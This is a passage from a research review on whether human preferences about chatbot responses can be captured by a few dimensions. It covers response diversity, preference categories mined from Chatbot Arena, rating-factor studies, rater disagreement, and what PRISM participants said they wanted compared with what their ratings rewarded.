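Statisticians speak of **range restriction** when a quantity varies too little in a sample to show its effect. Suppose two users both put a weight of 0.5 on helpfulness, but one puts 0.5 on humor and the other −0.5. These weights do not have to add up to 1. If they did, a learner could work out the humor weight by subtraction, with no evidence about humor at all. The logistic rule gives the chance that each user picks the first response of a pair:

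| Scores of the two responses (helpfulness, humor) | User who likes humor | User who dislikes humor |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) and (5, 2) | 73% | 73% |
| (7, 2) and (5, 2.2) | 71% | 75% |
| (7, 2) and (6, 6) | 18% | 92% |

In the first row, the responses are equally funny, so the users' humor weights don't affect their choices. The two users choose identically however many such pairs they judge, and a fitted model would need only a helpfulness weight to describe them. In the second row, the humor scores differ by 0.2, so the users' choices differ in principle, but a standard statistical test would need about 2,000 comparisons from each user to detect the difference reliably. In the third row, the test would need only a handful of comparisons from each user.

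Two qualities that always rise and fall together cause the same problem. If every reply that is one point more helpful is also one point funnier, choices reveal only the sum of a user's two weights. Users with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) would then choose each reply with the same probability, although the first cares mostly about helpfulness and the second mostly about humor. In general, choices cannot reveal more dimensions than there are independent ways in which the responses differ.

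Zhang and colleagues give an example in which someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If a model almost always writes secular replies, comparisons between its replies will rarely show who prefers which kind.

### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They first had about 200 people in each of the five countries judge sets of responses that expressed different values and write their own preferred answers to four prompts. Two of four value dimensions taken from earlier work stood out in distinguishing people's preferences.

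Both dimensions come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy and tolerance.

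For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for tips on public speaking, and chose among four short answers. One was the ordinary answer of Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers selected the other three from answers they had prompted the same model to write from different perspectives. Two took opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. In 70% of the sets, the dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's two. This survey is separate from the Community Alignment dataset, whose comparisons come from the 3,603 hired annotators.

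A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0, and a participant's score on each dimension was the average. Scores varied widely in every country, with most people near the middle. Countries differed little from one another, although the same dimensions explain a good deal of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

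They then gave the same prompts to 21 models available in early 2025, a different set from PRISM's 21. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. The judge matched the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

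Preference datasets usually get their candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt. Among sets of four English responses produced this way, only 15% included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text, did not reliably make the values more varied, because a model can vary its words a lot while expressing the same values.

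### Teaching a model a known preference

A further experiment tested whether such response sets can teach a model what someone wants. Zhang and colleagues used 5,463 of PRISM's opening prompts for training and 608 for testing. A GPT-4o judge replaced the human participants and always chose the response that best expressed one of the four values. The researchers therefore knew the preference in advance, so if a model failed to learn it from thousands of choices, the responses were the likely cause.

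They compared three ways of producing the four candidate responses:

- Llama 3.3 answered each prompt four times independently.
- PRISM's original responses, from its 21 models, served as candidates.
- Llama 3.3 wrote all four answers at once, after the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

Zhang and colleagues call the last approach **negatively correlated sampling**, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. For example, when GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, it agreed to chat every time, in almost the same words. When it wrote four answers together, one welcomed the chat as a valuable break, while another suggested spending just five minutes on the task. The instruction does not name any of the four values, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional response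 from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

The researchers then used four methods to adapt two Llama models to the judge's choices. One of these, direct preference optimization, trains a model to make chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The table gives its results for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the adapted model's win rate against the original when the same judge decided which answer better expressed the target value. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect.

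| Target value | One model, independent answers | PRISM's 21 models | One model, answers written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

A single model that wrote varied answers was more useful than 21 models that answered independently. Win rates ranged from 50% to 65% with PRISM's responses and from 55% to 96% with negatively correlated responses, across both models and all three training methods.

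Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from the usual kind of dataset, since PRISM's responses did shift the models toward survival values, with win rates of 60% to 65%. Negatively correlated sampling also did not always help. The fourth method puts ten examples of the judge's choices into the prompt instead of retraining the model. With this method, the smaller model's win rate for survival values was 43% with varied responses and 49% with PRISM's.

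The reinforcement learning method also makes the comparison less even. It penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and the researchers often needed a stronger penalty with the ordinary responses to stop the model from collapsing into refusals. A stronger penalty keeps the win rate closer to 50%. Direct preference optimization used the same penalty for every row of the table, so its results are cleaner evidence.

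The judge agreed with hand labels on 86% of a test set for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Because the judge both set the target and measured success, its mistakes are part of the preference that the models had to learn. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that narrow response sets can hide a preference that is known to exist, but it does not show how many such preferences real people have.

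### Could varied responses exaggerate disagreement?

The survey of 15,000 people provides the evidence about real tastes, but its design may overstate how much those tastes differ. Three of the four answers were included to stand out on a single value. A participant with no interest in tradition still had to pick an answer, and picking any answer other than the ordinary one changed that person's score.

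Participants chose the ordinary answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the ordinary answer usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two answers of that kind to choose from. Including these choices shifts the scores toward self-expression in every country, though many people still score on the survival side.

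Leaving out the ordinary answers also makes each person's score rest on very few choices. Of a participant's 20 prompts, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, or seven for each if the split was even. Without the ordinary answers, an American participant has about three choices left per dimension. With so few choices, about 30% of people choosing at random among the other three answers would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 on a given dimension. Their scores as a group would cluster around the middle, as the real participants' scores did.

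The 41% figure has the same weakness. If the lowest model scores were around 0.5 on both dimensions, about 40% of people choosing at random would score at least that high on both. Participants often chose the ordinary answer, which suggests they were not choosing at random, but the spread of scores cannot separate lasting differences in values from noise. A better test would check whether a person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

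Participants also judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have used different criteria for answers to their own prompts. A difference that matters to someone comparing four contrasting answers may rarely matter to someone who asks a chatbot for travel tips and reads one reply.

The two value dimensions are themselves a low-dimensional summary, which Inglehart and Welzel obtained by condensing the answers to many survey questions into two factors. The study shows that ordinary responses miss these two dimensions, which is a problem for a model that can trade off only helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. But the result is equally consistent with five well-chosen dimensions being enough and with people needing fifty. Zhang and colleagues built each set of survey answers around one of four dimensions, so the survey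 was unlikely to reveal a fifth. They say that they chose the two value dimensions to establish a negative result, and that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling is weaker because they tested it only on those two.

Other work suggests that a simple instruction may not be enough to get varied text. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that models' book reviews and code were less diverse than their training data. For example, models wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers. Changing the sampling method or the prompt did not fix this. The two results may be compatible, since matching the diversity of real reviews is harder than getting one dissenting answer into a set of four.

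Even when the candidate responses vary, individual differences may be hard to predict. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not reliably improve held-out pairwise accuracy on either dataset, including Community Alignment. They also found that longer responses were no more likely to be chosen in Community Alignment. People there might not care about length, some might like it as much as others dislike it, or the responses might have differed too little in length to reveal a preference (range restriction). The average result is consistent with all three explanations.

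### What a fair count would need

A dataset for counting the dimensions of preference would need responses that vary independently on many qualities. For each prompt, both the long and the short responses should include warm and cool ones, so that a preference for length isn't mistaken for a preference for warmth. Several people should judge the same responses, because otherwise an apparent difference between people may be a difference between the responses they saw.

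Eldagla and colleagues built an artificial dataset along these lines. A language model wrote 1,200 responses, one at the high end and one at the low end of ten concepts for each of 60 prompts, and 60 simulated users with known tastes judged the same pool. The researchers did not write separate responses for each user, because a model could then predict every choice by detecting whom a response was written for, without learning that user's tastes. A version with human judges would also have to repeat some pairs to estimate noise.

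Counting named qualities can overstate how many distinct qualities there are, since several names may describe one thing. Eldagla and colleagues started with eleven concepts, including confidence, formatting, safety and values. Inside the reward model they used, the eleven spanned the equivalent of about 3.5 independent directions, and safety and values were almost identical. This result may reflect that reward model as much as the concepts. The concepts also depended on who wrote the examples. When a second language model wrote the examples of repetitive and non-repetitive text, the new direction for repetition had little relation to the first and pointed slightly the opposite way.

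A fair count also requires checking that the method can detect individual tastes that exist. Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM by altering the numbers that represent its responses, so that half of the users favored one direction and the other half its opposite. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough comparisons per person to reveal a strong taste, but the test does not show whether PRISM's responses vary enough, because the researchers added the variation.

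Synthetic data can easily supply varied responses, but not people's judgments of them. For *PLURAL*, a dataset from July 2026, a language model used people's answers to an international values survey to write prompts, each with two responses, one of which that person would supposedly prefer. The respondents never saw these texts. A count of dimensions in *PLURAL* would therefore reflect the survey's questions and the language model's inferences from the answers.

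Real people could not compare every combination of qualities, since ten qualities, each either high or low, make 1,024 kinds of response to every prompt. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) compute which lists of responses to show people, and how often, so that their answers are as informative as possible for a preference model. This method can spread a limited number of comparisons over the qualities in the model, but it isn't designed to vary qualities the model leaves out. To find those, researchers would need to let people say what was missing. Zhang and colleagues did this in their first small study by inviting participants to describe another response if none of those offered was what they wanted.

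## Categories and features extracted from people's choices

Researchers have used existing datasets to work out why people chose as they did, and some conclude that a short list of reasons is enough. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) makes the strongest claim, reporting that 21 categories of preference capture more than 89% of the variation between individuals. If that is right, a model with about two dozen adjustable settings could serve almost everyone.

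### Twenty-one categories from 18,319 votes

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and picks the better answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues began with 33,000 conversations and kept those that were in English, had a single exchange and ended with a clear winner. That left 18,319, which they processed in three steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o each question, both answers and the visitor's vote, and asked it for the most likely stylistic reasons for the vote. It had to phrase each reason as wanting more of something, so a liking for short answers became "conciseness". This produced 4,469 distinct reasons.
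2. GPT-4o merged similar reasons, working through random batches of fewer than 250 at a time, until 230 clusters remained.
3. The researchers kept the clusters that applied to at least 1% of the votes, and 21 passed.

Most votes have two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The 13 categories not shown in the table each apply to 1% to 4% of votes.

| Category | Share of votes | Distinct reasons merged into it |
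|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% | 474 |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% | 414 |
| Accuracy | 28.5% | 248 |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 28 |
| Relevance | 15.1% | 202 |
| Engagement | 11.2% | 237 |
| Innovation | 5.2% | 96 |
| Humor | 1.4% | 15 |

Clarity, thoroughness and accuracy make up about 60% of all the labels in the 21 categories. Humor, a common axis in steerable models, makes up less than 1%, and no category corresponds to harmlessness. This evidence favors a small number of dimensions, but it gives little support to the two or three used in most published Pareto fronts.

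The number 21 is not a count of independent dimensions either. Conciseness and thoroughness are partly opposite ends of one scale, but they count separately because every reason must be stated as a preference for more of something. If weights could be negative, one dimension could represent both.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested whether they could use the categories to steer a model. For each category, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the votes with that label, and a language model then judged whether the trained models showed more of the quality. Close to 40% of the categories improved significantly. Training on conciseness shortened answers by about 60%. But clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and relevance improved in neither model, and one model became less clear after training on clarity. The researchers suggest that their training method suits style better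 than facts, and that some categories had too few examples, though clarity had the most. Most of the qualities that were easiest to train explain few votes.

### What the 89% covers

Vodrahalli and colleagues variously describe the 89% as a share of the variation across individuals, of the dataset, and of the 4,469 reasons. The last description does not match their tables, where the 21 categories contain 2,752 of the reasons, or 62%. The 89% probably weights each reason by how often it occurs. In any case, it is a share of labels, which cannot show how people differ.

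Two hypothetical websites illustrate the problem. Each has 1,000 visitors who vote ten times. On the first site, every visitor votes five times for the clearer answer and five times for the funnier one. On the second, 500 visitors always vote for the clearer answer and 500 always vote for the funnier one. Both sites produce the same labels, half clarity and half humor, and two categories cover all of them. Yet visitors to the first site all have the same tastes, while the second site has two groups with opposite tastes. Telling the sites apart requires following the same visitors across several votes, and the study treated each vote separately.

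Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their result with psychologists' short lists of personality traits and with "eigenfaces", a small set of standard faces that can be mixed to approximate most real ones. Both methods start with many measurements of each person or face and look for measurements that vary together. The equivalent here would be to start with many choices from each user. They leave that step to future work, where they suggest representing each user as a combination of the 21 preferences.

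The 1% threshold may also have removed the most personal tastes. The 209 of 230 clusters it excluded hold 38% of the distinct reasons. A taste that decides only 0.5% of all votes could still decide most of the votes of a small group of people.

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the categories by showing 50 people in the United States 20 votes each and asking why the winning answer had won. The raters could tick several reasons from a list, which contained the reason GPT-4o had written for that pair, four reasons from other votes, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences.

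The 8.35% measures how often raters thought the listed reasons were incomplete, not how often the 21 categories miss a voter's actual reason. The raters were explaining other people's votes, and the instructions said that "most people" preferred the winner, although each vote came from one visitor. Every list also included a reason GPT-4o had tailored to the pair.

### Features found before looking at the votes

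In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues first find how the two responses in a pair differ, without using the votes. They then test which differences predict people's choices. This avoids asking a language model to guess at people's motives.

The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, then compresses the difference. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign indicates which response has more of the quality it represents. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature, and another model checks the name against 300 new pairs.

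This procedure separates two things that a simple count of categories would mix:

- **Measurable preferences** are the qualities that differ between the responses in a dataset. They limit what votes on those responses can reveal, as range restriction does.
- **Expressed preferences** are the measurable ones that actually predict people's votes.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. They measured prediction with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random pair in which the first response won above a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The 32 features reached an average AUC of 0.672, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model they trained on the full text reached 0.766.

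The features achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on Chatbot Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Adding more features made them more redundant and barely improved prediction. These results are better evidence than the 21 categories that a few dimensions capture people's preferences, because the features were tested on votes that the researchers had not used to fit them.

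The features, though, mostly predict what people have in common. The reward model and the 32 features each make one prediction for a pair of responses, whoever is judging. So the 93% is a share of the common preferences that a reward model can find, and it would be just as high if people's remaining differences took a hundred dimensions to describe. Movva and colleagues did fit separate weights for individual annotators in one dataset, which improved prediction slightly.

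Thirty-two features may be enough for each dataset, but the features differ between datasets because the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, where 21 models answered independently, many features concern style, tone and whether the response engages with the topic. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote deliberately varied answers, the features concern content, such as whether a response recommends luxury or budget options.

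The two studies also give different accounts of Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues, who used newer and larger releases of its votes, found that refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. None of the 21 categories covers refusals. Formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raises the chance by 19 points, and the two responses differ in formatting in 45% of pairs. The closest category, organization, applies to 2.9% of votes. Newer models may format their responses more, but GPT-4o may also have given respectable-sounding reasons, such as clarity, for votes that depended on something else.

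The refusal feature also affects what a reward model learns. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores did not fall significantly.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, which allows a further check on the features. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with a third for randomly chosen inactive features. The remaining explanations may be vague or give reasons that the features miss. *From Weights to Words* asks people for their own reasons, aiming to find dimensions that automated feature discovery has not captured.

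### The same quality, liked in one dataset and disliked in another

The table shows some of the larger effects Movva and colleagues found. Each figure is the change in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature, after adjusting for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
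| HH | Goes along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

Refusing lowers a response's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena, while answering violent or illegal requests lowers it on HH. Flippant jokes raise the chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it on HH. For this comparison, a language model judged the same feature in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, so differences between the autoencoders do not explain the reversal.

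Two datasets with opposite preferences can share one axis if its weight can be negative, as Reddit and HH could for humor. Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out.

It is unclear whether the reversals come from differences between the people, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, their responses and the purpose of the ratings. A Reddit user may upvote a joke that they would not want from an assistant.

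Participants in PRISM disliked both answers with definite opinions and answers that declined to take any position, which suggests they prefer something in between. No fixed weight on a single axis for how opinionated an answer is would express this, just as no fixed weight on length would express the preference of the reader who wants 300 words. The 32 features can express it because the two extremes are separate features, each with a negative weight.

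The sustainability result shows that a feature's name can mislead. People rejected responses that emphasized sustainability, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. People probably disliked the irrelevant material rather than sustainability itself. A reward model that learned to penalize sustainability in general would also do so on questions where the subject matters.

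### One overall judgment behind five ratings

Another way to look for dimensions is to ask people to rate several qualities directly. Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies, does this in a project called HUMAINE. Prolific also supplied the 50 raters who checked the 21 categories.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of Prolific, describes the pilot. The 514 participants, chosen to represent the US population, each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, using a different model for each task. After each task, they gave about 30 ratings of qualities ranging from accuracy to cultural awareness. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why ratings rise and fall together.

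The ratings reduced to four factors: task performance and reasoning, communication style, smoothness of the interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. When Petrova and colleagues tried to fit the five factors they expected from theory, the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" was 1.006. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the two factors could not be distinguished in the data. They conclude that participants don't seem to make fine distinctions between many of the qualities.

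In their main study, Petrova and colleagues asked 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to talk to two anonymous models at once, compare them on the four factors and choose an overall winner. Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10%. The models may have been equally safe, or ordinary conversations may give people little chance to judge safety. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that creativity, humor and empathy may matter in some contexts and that their list of dimensions may be incomplete.

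Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data through June 2026, finds even less variety. A single factor explains 65% of the variance across the five ratings, compared with about 20% if the ratings were unrelated. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which people form an overall impression of which model they prefer and their ratings of the separate qualities largely reflect it.

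This finding means that one person's five ratings of a pair tend to agree with one another, not that different people want the same thing. Two people can each have a single overall impression and prefer opposite models, and the factor would still explain 65% of the variance. The halo effect also makes such ratings a poor way to count dimensions, because someone who prefers a model for its humor may also rate it higher on reasoning.

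The ratings do contain some evidence of trade-offs. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes that had a clear overall winner into three groups:

| Group | Share of votes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | About 42% | All four qualities favor the overall winner, with at most one tie |
| Focus | About 41% | Some qualities favor the winner and the others are tied |
| Flip | About 17% | At least one quality favors the loser |

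If weights cannot be negative, only the flips provide information about a person's weights. When every untied quality favors one model, that model wins under any positive weights. So in about five out of six votes, people's weights on these four qualities could not have changed the result.

People are somewhat consistent in how they judge. Prolific found that, among the 9,681 people with at least two comparisons, people who had shown a particular rating pattern were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. This may reflect stable weights, but a habit of ticking "tie" would also produce this result.

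### Close calls that no method predicted

Prolific also tried to predict the overall winner from the conversation. It used measurements such as length, structure and flattery, as well as quality scores from language models, and reached about 66% accuracy. Several attempts to improve on this failed:

- Text embeddings did worse, at about 59%.
- A language model that read both conversations and picked a winner changed accuracy by about a point, even when it also had the rater's own past reasoning.
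- A model that sorted raters into hidden groups with different preferences gave no improvement.
- Features that a language model proposed after seeing people's choices made predictions 1.4 points worse when the company scored them without revealing who had won.

The last result is a warning about the 21 categories, because GPT-4o also knew the winner when it listed reasons. Prolific describes the explanations in its own test as confident rationalizations, and they did not help predict the votes in blind testing.

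Most of the errors came from close calls, where the two conversations scored about equally on everything Prolific could measure. People's choices in these cases may depend on something Prolific's methods cannot detect, or the same people might choose differently a second time. The company plans to find out by showing people the same comparisons twice.

The failure to predict choices from what was known about each person is also only weak evidence that personal differences are small. The 23,707 people cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner, about two each, and only 2,386 people made five or more comparisons. Two votes are too few to learn a person's taste, especially since most votes reveal nothing about weights.

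The 65% and the 66% measure different things, though Prolific suggests that their match is probably not a coincidence. One is a share of the variance in ratings, and the other is a rate of correct guesses, which would be 50% by chance. If the five ratings were identical, one factor would explain 100% of their variance, yet the votes might be no easier to predict from the conversation.

Prolific also has an interest in the result, since it sells access to human participants and would benefit from a finding that software cannot replace their judgments. It does not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the prediction tests on them. However, the limit is close to one found elsewhere. The reward models that Movva and colleagues trained on Community Alignment reached 68.6% with 3 billion parameters and 68.7% with 8 billion. One of Prolific's findings also seems to go against its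 interest. The company recruits samples balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, yet reports that demographic groups explain only about 1% of how people judge. Small differences in preference between groups can still move models several places in a ranking when averaged over thousands of votes.

HUMAINE also shows how an effect attributed to a feature can come partly from something else. Across all votes, an answer's odds of winning were 1.33 times as high for each standard deviation by which it was more flattering than its rival. After adjusting for the overall strength of the models, the figure was 1.12, so Prolific attributes about 60% of the original effect to which models wrote the answers. Movva and colleagues adjusted their features for length but not for the model, and they caution that the features may not cause people's choices.

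### Do people mean the same thing by an axis?

Counting dimensions assumes that people agree on how much of each quality a response has and differ only in how much they care about each one. If they disagree on the scores, the fixed-weight model needs a personal score rᵢₖ(x, y) for each user i instead of a shared score rₖ(x, y).

Some disagreements of this kind don't cause problems. If a user scores every response two points lower on harmlessness than the developer's scorer, the differences between responses stay the same, and so do the user's choices. If the user's scores are spread twice as widely, doubling the weight on harmlessness corrects for it. Problems arise when the user ranks responses in a different order than the scorer.

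Suppose the scorer rates a frank answer about contraception 4 for harmlessness and a vague one 7, but a user thinks the frank answer is safer because vagueness could mislead someone. The same user agrees with the scorer that instructions for making a poison deserve a 1 and that a polite refusal deserves a 9. If the responses are otherwise equal, a positive weight on harmlessness selects the vague answer, a negative weight selects the poison instructions, and a weight of zero leaves both choices to chance. No weight reliably selects the user's preferred response in both cases, because the problem is in the harmlessness scores themselves.

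Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* that people score the same responses differently. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each participant rated five responses, and each response had at least two raters and 3.1 on average. Participants first read the same definitions of these five qualities. Toxicity, for example, meant language that shows rudeness, disrespect or threats, or attacks cultural, racial or gender groups.

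On average across the five qualities, raters disagreed on the score for 85.3% of responses. Small differences in scoring are enough to produce a rate this high. If three raters each gave the typical score half the time, and the scores just above and below it a quarter of the time each, they would disagree on 84% of responses.

A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the six groups that Ali and colleagues examined. People who shared a gender, political leaning or ethnicity still agreed only modestly about what was toxic.

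Men also rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the score itself. The regression estimates one shift per group across all responses. This kind of disagreement is harmless because if men scored every response slightly lower on toxicity, comparing two responses would still give the same result for men and women.

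The low alpha could reflect harmful disagreement, noise, or differences in how people use the scale. With five responses per person and about three people per response, the study cannot show how often two people put the same responses in opposite orders.

The material also made disagreement more likely. The prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad behavior. The responses came from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. People might agree more about the toxicity of responses on less contentious topics, such as travel.

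In HUMAINE, by contrast, the relationship between each rating and the common factor varied by less than 0.04 across ages, ethnicities and the two countries. Prolific concludes that people in different groups do not use the ratings differently. This result rules out some differences in what the ratings mean to people, such as one group treating trust as part of an overall judgment and another treating it as separate, but two groups could still give the same answer different ratings for trust.

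Developers have to turn such disagreements into one scorer, and their method affects the result. When Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic, using every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on an automatic judge's scale, compared with 0.158 for the majority's rating and 0.039 for only responses with unanimous ratings. Unanimous ratings covered only about 15% of responses, so a lack of data probably explains part of their smaller effect. Training on different groups' ratings mattered less. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's.

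## What the same people say they want and what their ratings reward

**Stated preferences**, which people report, often differ from **revealed preferences**, which an observer infers from what people choose. If a short questionnaire predicted which responses a person would reward, a developer could set a new user's weights in a minute, without collecting any ratings. PRISM lets us compare the two kinds of preference because its participants answered a survey before they rated any responses.

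### What people ask for

In the survey, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They answered with a slider from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", and the software recorded each answer as a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the answers of the 1,396 people who went on to hold conversations.

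| Quality of the responses | Average importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 |
| Well-written and coherent | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 25.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.8 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | 22.2 |
| Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 | 26.3 |

Nearly everyone wanted helpful, factual and well-written answers. Scores for these qualities bunch near the top of the scale, so we can learn little from them about how people differ. People disagreed most about whether a model should reflect their own values, and scores for that question spread across the whole scale.

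Participants also wrote, in their own words, the principles an AI should follow. Kirk and colleagues found that the main themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. Of these, only harmlessness is a common axis in steerable models. There was also a box marked "Other", where 332 people wrote answers, often repeating the listed qualities but sometimes adding new ones.

Some of the additions describe features of a reply that a scorer could measure, such as being short or admitting when the model doesn't know. Others contradict each other. Some participants wanted a model that sounds human, while others wanted one that "doesn't pretend to be human". Some asked for sensitivity to indigenous views and others for Western cultural norms. A single axis could represent either disagreement, but only if its weight can be negative.

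Several requests were about the system rather than its replies. Participants wanted it to keep their information confidential, respect copyright, and not push the views of whoever controls it. No reward axis can represent the wish for privacy, because two models could write the same reply even if only one of them stores the user's data.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is a much larger study. Over one week in December 2025, a version of the company's chatbot, Claude, interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. Claude then assigned each person's main wish to one of nine categories. The largest, at 18.8%, was doing better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Personal growth and wellbeing (13.7%), help with organizing life (13.5%) and more free time (11.1%) came next, and creative expression (5.6%) came last.

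These categories are purposes, so they don't translate directly into qualities of a reply. The answers also depended on follow-up questions. Many people first talked about productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about time with their families.

People's worries resemble reward dimensions more closely. Unreliable answers worried 26.7% of people, while 11.7% thought AI was too restricted and 10.8% thought it was too agreeable. Someone who dislikes refusals may also dislike flattery, so a single dimension from strict to permissive would serve that person badly.

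The same person often had opposing wishes. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A weight on warmth can't express both the wish for support and the fear of dependence, because dependence builds up over many conversations, while a reward axis scores one reply at a time.

The interviews are weaker evidence about how common each wish is. Everyone interviewed already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic's own model conducted the interviews and sorted the answers, and the company has an interest in how people see its product.

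### What the ratings rewarded

To compare these priorities with the ratings, Chen and Zheng analyzed 29,347 responses from the opening turns of 7,978 conversations and computed twelve features from the text of each. Seven were stand-ins for the seven qualities in the table above. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words, and for "helpful and relevant", they measured how close the response was in meaning to the prompt. The other five, which the survey had not mentioned, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or validation, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers.

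Chen and Zheng compared only responses to the same prompt, rated by the same person. This removes the effect of generous raters and of prompts that are easy to answer. Their model of a rating is

rating = level of the conversation + Σₖ βₖ xₖ + effect of the model that wrote the response + effect of its position on the screen + error

where xₖ is the amount of feature k in the response, measured in standard deviations, and βₖ is its weight. All participants share the same weights, so the β values are a shared direction.

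| Feature | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating per standard deviation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as "helpful and relevant" | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as "well-written and coherent" | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Yes, as "safe" | +0.05 |

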